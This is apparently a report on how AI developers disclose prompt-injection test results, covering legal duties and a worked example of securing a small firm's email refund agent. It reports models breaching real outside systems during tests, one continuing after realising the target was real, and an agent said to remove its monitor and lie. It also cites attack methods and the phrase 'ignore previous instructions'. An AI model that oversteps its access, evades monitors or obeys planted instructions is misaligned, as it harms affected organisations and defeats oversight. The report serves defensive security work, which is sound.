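None of the three scores is a good guide to agent security. *AI Transparency Atlas* does not list agents or prompt injection among its topics, and none of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators is specifically about prompt injection. Wan and colleagues have an indicator on agent protocols, but it covers which standards a model supports for connecting to tools, not whether those connections are secure.

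Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) bases its Transparency Index scores on models including o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all of which their developers have since replaced. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before, but Wan and colleagues had also rewritten the indicators and added new companies, so the size of the fall is not a reliable measure of how much secrecy increased.

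### Tests of the model instead of the agent

The most important gap for downstream developers is that most published tests cover the model, not the agent built on it. Leon Staufer, who led the AI Agent Index, told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little or nothing about the agent.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues make a similar complaint about system cards, which should describe the whole product but mostly describe the model. The cards leave out connectors, logging, access controls and the servers that run the model. For example, a company might have an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching internal documents. If the search tool doesn't check who may read each file, an intern can ask about salaries and get a correct answer from a confidential spreadsheet. This leak doesn't require an attack, and a more robust model wouldn't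 prevent it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues therefore argue that the permissions on the document store can matter more than the choice of model.

It is often unclear who should test such a product. A company like HubSpot chooses the model and supplies the tools, but its customers decide what the agent does and when it runs. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 enterprise agents offered guardrails customers could set up but had no documented sandbox. If a customer assumes the supplier has handled security, the agent may be left unsecured.

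A supplier can't test every configuration, but it could publish results for the default one. It could also publish the test, so customers could repeat it after connecting their own tools.

### Which safeguards were on

A test result is also hard to use if the reader doesn't know which safeguards were on. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's 0.5% browser rate for Opus 4.8 came from products with all their safeguards, whereas the programming interface provides the model without them. A company that uses the model through that interface and quotes the 0.5% to its customers would be giving them a figure measured with safeguards its own product may lack.

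VentureBeat recommends getting written confirmation of which figure applies. The question should cover which safeguards were on, because they come in several combinations. For example, Anthropic's browser results for Opus 5 leave out the setting in which Claude Cowork runs probes alone. A useful answer would include each safeguard, its settings and the rate of false alarms.

Wan and colleagues' indicators show that this information is normal to ask for. The indicators separately cover protections in the developer's own products, for outside developers and for business customers. They also cover whether the developer has measured the effectiveness of protections added during training, and whether outsiders could repeat the measurement.

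### Who checks the results

Outsiders can rarely repeat these measurements. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish many evaluations but often too little detail about their methods. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests of the model's abilities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may also have trained on attacks similar to those in the prompt injection tests, which casts doubt on those results too.

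The reviewers can't fill this gap themselves. The Future of Life Institute relied on public documents and a survey, and had to assume that official reports were true. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each. These grades are expert opinions about what the companies disclosed.

The institute's own views on AI policy also affect what it measures. For example, a company's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether it has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and on whether it answered the institute's survey. A buyer who wants to know whether an email agent is secure can ignore that grade.

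Outside testing is better evidence, but outside testers are not always independent. The institute's survey rightly asked companies about their financial ties to each evaluator. Gray Swan, for example, sells security testing. Its results may still be correct, but this is a reason to want several testers, including some that don't depend on AI developers for business.

### Incidents and fixes

Test results also can't replace a record of what has gone wrong. Sidhpurwala and colleagues complain that system cards don't list the security and safety problems that a new version fixes. Ordinary software has such a record. A flaw found in a web browser, for example, usually gets a public number, and users can check whether their version contains the fix.

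Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose the same for AI. In their invented example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the problem a number, strengthens a guardrail, changes the chatbot's instructions and records all this in a new version of the card. Buyers of GPT-5.5 could have learned from a record like this why it resisted fewer connector attacks than its predecessor, which OpenAI didn't explain.

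Prompt injection doesn't fit the software model perfectly, because a developer can rarely say it has fixed the problem. Training might reduce an attack's success rate from 8% to 1%, so an entry should give the rate before and after the change and the number of attempts. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also acknowledge that if each company numbers its own problems, the numbers may overlap or cause confusion.

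#### Anthropic's July disclosure

The value of incident reports became clear in July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had gained access to Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs:

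- Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to an organisation's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and gained access to a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That would round to 0.00% in a table of attack success rates, yet those runs affected three organisations. A prompt injection test would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had planted instructions for the models to follow.

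Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review, but the earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and identified the three incidents the next day, 24 July. It notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had helped run the tests, on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. Even the three days between discovery and notification matter to an organisation whose data is exposed.

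Anthropic calls its review proactive, but it began only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the test records more thoroughly. Still, the sequence of events is a strong argument for publishing incidents, because OpenAI's report led Anthropic to search its own records, and as a result organisations learned about intrusions they had missed.

Anthropic's account is unusually frank. It reports, for example, that Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that it had reached a real system. Anthropic also argues that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that the safeguards in its released products would have blocked the behaviour. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic is the only source for them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes its account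 to Anthropic's post, so it is not independent confirmation.

The post doesn't mention telling any government. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments, but its evidence ends on 3 June, seven weeks before these disclosures. The indicator is also one of ten in the grade for information sharing, so Anthropic's B+ doesn't show how well it reports incidents.

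Affected organisations can report an incident only if they can identify the agent responsible. Staufer and colleagues found that six agents use browser identifiers that make them look like ordinary human visitors. ChatGPT agent was the only one that cryptographically signed its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. More developers should sign their agents' requests, because without a signature a website owner may not know which company to contact.

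### The case for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A list of working attacks or a classifier's exact alarm threshold would help criminals. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal for this reason, and Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks from its competitions private. A company may also fear that customers or courts will treat an honest list of weaknesses as proof of negligence.

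Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat, an open-source software company, reply that critics once made the same objection to open-source software. In their view, publishing the code helped people find and fix flaws faster. They recommend making a system's design, test methods and general hazards public, but sharing working attacks and filter thresholds only with trusted people.

The comparison with software is imperfect because models can be harder to fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code within days, but a developer may need to retrain a model to make it resist a new kind of injection, and even then some attacks will still work. Publishing a working attack on a model can therefore do harm for longer, which is a good reason to withhold it. That reason doesn't extend to the success rate, the number of attempts, the surface tested or the list of safeguards, because a buyer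 learns much more than an attacker from knowing, for example, that 3.7% of attempts succeeded.

Some details are harder to decide whether to publish because they would help both customers and attackers. For example, if Google published its rules on which web addresses Gemini may open, customers could judge how strict the rules are, but an attacker could look for an address that the rules allow.

### What an auditor could see

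*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check a developer's safety and security claims and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report. Companies already give financial auditors and security testers confidential information under similar terms.

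An auditor could read Google's rules and report whether they are strict, search Anthropic's training data for attacks that resemble its tests, or count how often auto mode blocks legitimate work. A developer could protect especially sensitive material by letting a few members of the audit team read it only at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance that audits could provide. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for all leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.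 They consider the top two levels impossible for now.

Anthropic planned for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its July incidents. METR would get all the transcripts and some access to the models, while the public would at first get one lightly redacted transcript. About a month later, Anthropic still described the review as planned. The review could test the claim that the incidents were mainly operational failures, but only if METR is free to publish a different conclusion.

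Brundage and colleagues write that developers can now strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. An auditor who wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient. The group's proposals include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways to pay for audits. Some of the authors work at organisations that already assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work from the proposals. This doesn't refute their argument, but it makes the rules on independence more important.

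Audits also go out of date. An audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in July, for example, might not have applied to the version that ChatGPT used in August. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional detailed reviews with automatic monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident.

These audits would be expensive and would mainly cover the companies that make the most capable models. A small company that builds an agent on one of those models adds its own tools, instructions and permissions, which an audit of the model's developer would not examine.

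## What laws and industry guidance require developers to publish

Laws require frontier developers to disclose some information about their models to three audiences. The public can read what developers post on their websites, regulators can see confidential documents, and downstream developers are supposed to get the information they need to build on a model. A small company with its own agent is a downstream developer, but most of what it can read was written for the public.

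None of the laws below clearly requires Anthropic or OpenAI to publish the attack success rates in their system cards. Both companies publish them by choice, so they can change or drop a test at any time.

### What the EU AI Act gives downstream developers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The maker of such a model must give those companies enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum:

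- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy, licence, release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate the model
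- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the maker selected it

No item on this list is a test result, so a developer could supply every item for a model that follows every planted instruction it reads. The word "limitations" in Article 53 is broader than the list, and a high attack success rate is surely a limitation of a model sold for email agents. But a customer would have to rely on that general word to get the figure, and the same article lets developers protect trade secrets.

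Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a model with "systemic risk" to document its evaluation results and any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The maker must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but doesn't have to give it to customers. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, which probably includes every leading model.

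Makers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A company that builds on a small open model may therefore have no right to that documentation, though it can run its own attacks on the model.

### The Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation form marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream developers. The form covers largely the same information as the Act's annexes, including the model's properties, uses, training data and energy consumption, but has no field for an attack success rate.

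Developers who sign the Code's transparency chapter also agree to answer downstream developers' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the information is necessary to understand capabilities and limitations relevant to the downstream developer's system. This promise is more useful than the form. A company building an email agent could reasonably ask how often indirect injections succeed without the safeguards in the model developer's own products. The model developer could still refuse because the information is confidential, or reply that it never measured that configuration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain this promise.

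That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it chose. It publishes at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard if made public.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same four. Cyber offence means using a model to attack others. The Frontier Model Forum treats it separately from agent security, which concerns attacks on agents that people are using for harmless purposes.

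These reports can still cover prompt injection. For example, the Code requires safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, so a developer might test whether planted text can make a model help with a cyberattack. But the developer could leave out a separate test of whether planted text can make the model forward a customer's invoices.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

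Downstream developers can also file a complaint with the AI Office if they think a model's maker has broken the rules, which gives a small company some leverage when the maker ignores its questions. It is still uncertain how strictly the AI Office will interpret the duty to explain a model's limitations, and a company choosing a model this month will have to decide before any ruling.

### California, New York and Illinois

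California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. For each new frontier model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses, the restrictions on its use, and basic facts such as supported languages. A system card can serve as this report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and their reports must summarise their assessments of that risk and the role of outside evaluators.

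The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

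SB 53 does not cover ordinary prompt injection, so a developer can comply fully without testing for it. Suppose a planted instruction makes a company's payment agent send $40,000 to a criminal. The agent may have acted without oversight, and the transfer may be theft, but the loss is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. An injection that copied itself between thousands of agents and made them attack a payment network could be covered.

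The law's incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. These incidents mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The payment agent's mistake would not count. The public will see only anonymised summaries of reported incidents.

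New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it covers nearly the same developers and risks as the California law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Faster reports may help the state respond to a disaster, but customers won't learn from them how well a model resists instructions hidden in an email.

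Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual audits from 2028, though it appears to cover the same large developers and the same catastrophic risks. An auditor could catch a company that broke the commitments in its own safety framework, which is better than relying on the company's word. But the auditor would have nothing to check on prompt injection if the framework contains no commitments about it.

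The EU and state rules overlap so much that a developer can write one document for several of them. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's framework maps its controls to both the EU Code and the California law, and uses much the same threshold for deaths and damage as the California law. This saves work, but a risk missing from all the rules is likely to be missing from the document too.

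California has also sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may pressure developers to contain their own agents better. It is less likely to produce information about attacks on customers' agents, because the agents that breached Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test.

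### Federal measures in the United States

Federal measures so far are mostly voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for the government to get access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners do. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* describes the process as voluntary and notes that the order expressly rules out a permit requirement. The order gives buyers no right to see what the government learns about a model's weaknesses during that period.

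On 16 October, the standards institute NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* gives the agencies' definition of a control incident, which requires an agent to take significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's controls. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. Breaking out of a sandbox is therefore a control incident if the agent does it on its own, but not if it is following an instruction on a web page.

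The distinction makes sense for researchers who want to know why a model misbehaved, but it makes no difference to the organisation whose data the agent stole. The piece also criticises the practices for covering monitoring of the model, harness, computer and network but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Its author sells security services to companies with this problem, but the omission matters to any small company, because small companies control those accounts and usually can't see inside the model.

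### How the Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 3 June 2026 directly addresses ordinary prompt injection, which the laws mostly leave out. But the brief has no legal force, and its wording is permissive.

| Group | What the Forum writes about its role |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Can anticipate how others will use the model, assess general risks and help with safeguards further down the chain |
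| Deployers | Can isolate the agent, narrow its permissions, monitor it, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate |
| Tool and harness providers | Provide parts that others build into their agents |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Choose what to use the agent for and how much access to give it |

The list for deployers is the most concrete. This is partly fair, since only the deployer can decide whether an agent may send email, but it also benefits the Forum's members, which sell the models. The list for developers includes no step that an outsider could check, such as publishing an attack success rate or telling customers which safeguards come with the API.

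The entry for tool and harness providers defines them but lists no tasks for them. Yet the Frontier Model Forum warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and feed injections to the model, and that an agent may inherit weaknesses its developer doesn't know about. Suppose a small company adds another firm's calendar connector, which passes along hidden text from meeting invitations. The brief mentions directories of vetted tools and testing new tools in a sandbox, but those are precautions for companies that use the connector. It doesn't suggest that the connector's maker should test it or warn customers.

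The Forum also acknowledges that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks or adversarial testing methods. This is a fair objection to a law requiring every developer to report a score on one named test. Such a test could soon stop being useful, as ART did for Anthropic. A law could instead require developers to disclose the results and conditions of whatever prompt injection tests they already run.

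### OpenAI's proposals

On the day the Forum's brief appeared, OpenAI published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposes a national framework based on the state laws and a stronger role for CAISI. A federal law based on those state laws would probably share their focus on catastrophic risk. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to make rules mandatory. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release among the company's requests.

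The 21 October proposal, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, matters more to small companies. It asks governments to require model developers, deployers, users and "inference providers" (services that host and run models) to secure the systems they control. It defines deployers as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, which covers both a bank and a five-person firm with a customer service agent.

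The principle is sensible, because a model developer can't fix a customer's careless permissions. But a deployer can't judge how much protection its agent needs without knowing how often attacks on the underlying model succeed. OpenAI doesn't mention supplying that information when it summarises these duties. If lawmakers adopt the idea, they should also require developers to disclose their test results. Otherwise, a small company could be legally responsible for a weakness that its supplier had measured but not disclosed.

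### Asking for an attack rate

Suppose a ten-person company in Lyon is building an agent that reads suppliers' emails and prepares payments. It uses a model through the API, with thinking on and no extra classifier, and wants to know how often an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed. No current rule requires the model's developer to publish that figure or include it in the standard documentation.

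The company's best legal route is a request under the Code of Practice, if the developer signed the transparency chapter. The request should describe the company's set-up and ask how many attempts any rate is based on. This takes only an email, and even a reply that the developer never tested the configuration would be useful. A similar company that sells only in the United States probably can't rely on the Code, and the state laws give it no equivalent right.

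The EU has a stronger rule, which doesn't apply yet, for finished products that it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The maker of the finished product will have to state in its instructions the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that it tested and that customers can expect. For a recruitment agent that reads CVs from strangers, this could reasonably include an attack success rate. If the Lyon company built such an agent, it would have to produce any such figure itself.

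A contract can go further than any of these rules because it can specify the exact configuration and require notice when the model or its safeguards change. Large AI developers are unlikely to negotiate terms with a customer that has ten employees. A smaller supplier of finished agents may be more willing, particularly if the buyer asks before signing.

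## What a small developer can reuse: a worked example

A five-person company sells bicycle parts online and wants an agent to handle its customer email. The agent will read each message, search the web for facts such as recall notices, and issue refunds. It will run on a model that the company rents through an API. The company is invented, and so are these figures:

| Invented figure | Value |
|---|---|
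| Customer emails | 200 a day |
| Refunds | 12 a day, averaging $40 |
| Highest refund through the agent | $100 per order, $600 a day in total |
| Tokens the model processes per email | 30,000 in, 2,000 out |

Anyone can attack this agent by writing to customer service. An attacker could also plant text on a web page that the agent is likely to find, such as a fake recall notice for a popular brake.

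### Choosing a model

The agent calls tools but doesn't write code or operate a screen, so the company can ignore most of the published attack rates. The IPI benchmark and Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker are the closest matches to its agent. Google's Gemini 4 models and the newest Claude models do best on the tracker. The company shouldn't choose between them based on the small gaps in their results, because its refund desk will differ from any published scenario.

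The company picks Claude Opus 5.5. This model is weaker at refusing malicious users, and strangers can write to it, so the company needs limits that hold even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

Developer guides are a poor source of model recommendations because they go out of date. For example, OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* still recommends GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives more durable advice, telling developers to set a performance baseline with tests, meet their target with the best models, and then try smaller ones to save money.

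Switching from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 would save the company $12 a day at the invented volume of 6 million input tokens a day. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that Opus rereads from a cache, which is 0.05 times the normal input price, so the normal price is $4 per million. The same calculation gives $2 for Sonnet. The company should switch only after repeating its attack tests on Sonnet, because a smaller model can do its ordinary work well and still be easier to hijack.

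### What the API includes

The company now has to find out which of Anthropic's safeguards come with the API. The answer depends on which tools its agent uses.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes classifiers that automatically scan page text and screenshots for injections, and its *Computer use tool* describes the same protection for agents that operate a desktop. VentureBeat's statement in May that the API ships the model without safeguards is therefore too broad today.

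But these customers still get less protection than users of Anthropic's own browser product. According to Anthropic, Claude in Chrome has one classifier for incoming content and another that checks every action before it runs. The documentation for the API's browser tool describes only the check on incoming content. When something is flagged, Claude in Chrome blocks the action or pauses it for approval, while the API's classifiers steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, and Anthropic lets customers turn the classifiers off for such cases.

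The bicycle company uses neither of these tools. It writes its own email and refund tools and uses Anthropic's web search tool, which runs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* mentions automatic classifiers only for computer use and tells developers to screen the output of other tools themselves. The company should therefore assume that the model's training is the only protection it gets from Anthropic and that it has to build the rest itself.

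OpenAI's customers are in a similar position. According to its *Guardrails and human review*, applications built on OpenAI's API or its Agents SDK, a code library for agents, "don't automatically inherit" the review of actions that Codex has. But OpenAI publishes the Codex reviewer's policy as an example that developers can adapt.

| Protection | In the developer's own products | For API customers |
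|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Yes | Yes, in the same model |
| Scan of incoming content | In many Anthropic products | Included with Anthropic's browser and computer use tools; otherwise the customer builds it |
| Check on outgoing actions | Claude in Chrome, Codex | The customer builds it |
| Human approval | Built into the product | OpenAI's SDK can pause an action; the customer decides which ones and who approves |
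| Isolation | Built into the product | The customer supplies the browser, computer or container |

Which published rate applies depends on this difference. Anthropic found no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 when it tested Claude Cowork with auto mode on. A customer who builds a browser agent with the API tool gets a scan but apparently not auto mode's check on actions, and Anthropic publishes no browser rate for that combination. The rate without safeguards, where 3.70% of attempts succeeded, is a better starting point.

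### Restricting permissions

The company gives its agent tools that can do very little. The order tool returns only orders placed from the sender's address. The refund tool accepts an order number and a reason, and ordinary code then looks up the price and returns the money to the card used for the purchase. If an attacker forges a customer's address, the refund still goes to that customer. Customers receive one of a few fixed replies, so the agent can't write stolen data into an email.

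Web searches need special treatment because a search query can leak private data and a search result can contain an injection. The company runs each search in a separate model call that receives the name of the product but nothing about the customer. This call may return only a date, a link, and a yes or no on whether the product has been recalled. OpenAI recommends such fixed formats because they leave an attacker no free text in which to pass on instructions, but it warns that they don't remove the risk completely. For example, a fake recall notice could still produce a false "yes". Anthropic similarly warns that, in systems with several agents, an agent shouldn't trust another agent's summary more than the page it came from.

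#### Where to put the email

The two companies give different advice on how to pass an email to the model. Anthropic tells developers to put outside text only in tool results, never in the system prompt or ordinary user messages, because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results. OpenAI tells developers to keep untrusted text out of developer messages and pass it through user messages. A company that changes supplier should therefore rewrite this part of its harness and test it again.

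Anthropic also recommends labelling the email's source and encoding it as JSON, a data format with strict rules for where a piece of text begins and ends. An attacker then can't type a closing quotation mark and make the rest of the email look like part of the company's own instructions. The encoding takes a few lines of code and is worth using, but the attacker's words still reach the model, which may follow them.

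Anthropic's sample instructions need more work before a refund agent can use them. They tell the model to treat instructions in retrieved content as information to report, not as commands, so the agent would report an honest email saying "please refund order 1182" instead of acting on it. The company building the agent has to write a narrower rule, for example, that an email may request a refund on the sender's own order but may not change the refund policy or anything else.

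### Adding a sandbox and a guardrail model

This agent doesn't run code written by a model, so it needs only a simple sandbox. The company puts the harness in a standard container with a firewall that allows connections only to its mail service, order database and payment provider, and to the Claude API. The container needs no general internet access because Anthropic's servers carry out the web searches. The payment provider's key should permit only refunds.

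For the guardrail, the company chooses PromptGuard 2, which costs nothing per email. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, as it did with English prompts in Meta's test, it will flag about two of the example's assumed 200 emails a day by mistake. The company sends flagged emails to an employee instead of deleting them, so no customer loses a refund because of a false alarm.

The company could also have a small Claude model screen each tool result, using a sample prompt that Anthropic provides. With this prompt, the model checks whether the text contains instructions to take actions the user didn't request. It might flag every genuine refund request, so the company would have to reword the prompt and measure the false alarms.

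### Requiring approval for refunds

An employee approves every refund before any money moves. If each approval takes two minutes, a figure made up for this example, 12 refunds take 24 minutes a day. That is manageable, and the requests are few enough for the employee to read properly.

OpenAI advises developers to keep approvals on for every operation of an outside connector, including reading, but that would be a mistake here. If the agent used three tools per email, an employee would get 600 approval requests a day and would soon approve them without looking. OpenAI's newer guide more sensibly reserves approval for sensitive actions, such as cancellations and edits.

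The mechanism in OpenAI's SDK shows how approval works:

1. The developer marks a tool as needing approval.
2. When the model requests that tool, the SDK records the request and pauses the run.
3. The application shows the request to a person, who approves or rejects it.
4. The run continues from the same point. If the person needs hours to decide, the application can save the paused run and load it later.

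Developers should read OpenAI's sample code for this before copying it. The sample prints each pending request and then approves it automatically. That is fine for showing the commands, but a refund agent using the same code would issue refunds without a person approving them. The bicycle company uses Claude, so it could write the same pause into its own harness.

The check has to run before each action. Anthropic notes that Claude can return several actions in one response when it operates a computer, so a harness that asks for approval only once per response could let a refund through along with the other actions. The approval screen should show the order record and the customer's original email, not just the agent's summary, because a hijacked agent could write a convincing reason for a bad refund. If nobody answers, the request should expire without issuing the refund.

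OpenAI uses a mistaken refund to illustrate how agents go wrong, and it considers clearer instructions and examples the best remedy. Clear instructions will prevent many accidental mistakes, but they are a weak control on payments. The hypothetical limits of $100 per order and $600 a day should be in the payment code, where the model can't change them. With these limits, the company loses at most $600 a day even if an attacker controls the agent completely and the employee approves everything. Google's published refund agent has a similar transaction limit.

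### How many scenarios to test

The company can check its fixed limits with ordinary software tests. It calls the refund tool directly, requests a $10,000 refund and confirms that the tool rejects it. Any failure in these tests is a bug to fix. The model's behaviour varies, so testing it requires some statistics.

Suppose the agent is vulnerable in a share *p* of all scenarios, and the company tests *n* independent ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, that value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

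| Scenarios tested, none failed | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | about 5% |
| 129 | about 2.3% |
| 300 | about 1% |

The row for 129 scenarios corresponds to Anthropic's browser test. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or just under 8% for 60 scenarios.

The rule assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will face. A developer can't sample future attacks, so the bound is valid only for attacks like the ones in the test. Sixty versions of "ignore previous instructions" are so similar that they would count as little more than one scenario.

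#### Why repeated attempts add less

Adding scenarios can reveal weaknesses that repeating the same scenarios would miss. Suppose an attack always succeeds in one scenario in ten and never succeeds in the others. A test of 60 different scenarios with one attempt each would miss the problem only 0.2% of the time. A test of six scenarios with ten attempts each also has 60 attempts, but it would miss the problem 53% of the time (0.9^6) because every attempt in the same scenario gives the same result.

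Some repetition is useful because attacks that exploit a real weakness don't succeed every time. In the one computer-use scenario where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, about 7.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, a test of ten independent attempts would miss the weakness about 46% of the time.

For an average success rate, a standard formula converts the attempts in a test into an equivalent number of independent attempts. With *m* attempts in each of *n* scenarios, that number is *nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *r* measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Making 10 attempts in each of 60 scenarios is equivalent to making about 109 independent attempts if *r* is 0.5. For the 3/*n* rule, the company should always count scenarios, so *n* is 60 even if it makes 600 attempts.

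### What a modest test costs

The company plans 800 runs: 60 attack scenarios with ten differently worded attempts each, plus 200 harmless emails to measure false alarms and wrongly refused refunds. In the attack runs, it uses prepared results instead of the search tool so that the planted text always appears.

The input and search prices come from Anthropic, which charged $10 per 1,000 searches in March 2026. The output price is assumed to be five times the input price, and the token counts are the invented ones above.

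| Item | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million input tokens | $96 | $48 |
| 1.6 million output tokens (assumed price) | $32 | $16 |
| 200 real searches in the harmless runs | $2 | $2 |
| Total | $130 | $66 |

The employees' time costs far more. If each scenario takes 20 minutes to write, a figure invented for this example, 60 scenarios take 20 hours. Lowering the bound from 5% to 1% would require 300 scenarios and 100 hours of writing, while the bill for Opus 5.5 would rise only to about $514. Once the scenarios are written, the company can afford to rerun them whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

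The company can borrow AgentDojo's method and have a program check the test payment account after each run. It should write most of the attacks itself, because public ones rarely involve refunds. Its attacks could include an email that claims a manager has already approved the payment, a forwarded message with a false refund policy, and a recall page that says every order qualifies. After the first round, a tester should rewrite the attacks that failed, as a persistent attacker would.

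Anthropic advises developers to confirm that the model ignores the injections and that screening and confirmation catch the rest. The company should record separately whether the guardrail flagged the email, whether the model asked for a wrong refund, and whether the employee approved it. Otherwise, a careful employee could catch the wrong refunds, and the company would learn that the model is easy to hijack only when someone else took over the approvals. The company can test the employee by mixing a few prepared bad requests into the approval queue in test mode.

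VentureBeat recommends setting a pass threshold and not releasing an agent that misses it. The company should set the threshold before the test, so that nobody is tempted to adjust it to excuse a bad result. If the company fixes a weakness, it needs new scenarios to test the fix, because passing the old ones mainly shows that the fix works on them. Even 20 new scenarios without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate.

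The company must keep testing after release. Anthropic points out that the log may show only a normal, authorised request after a successful injection, so the company should compare a sample of approved refunds with the original emails every week.

### Comparing what developers can reuse

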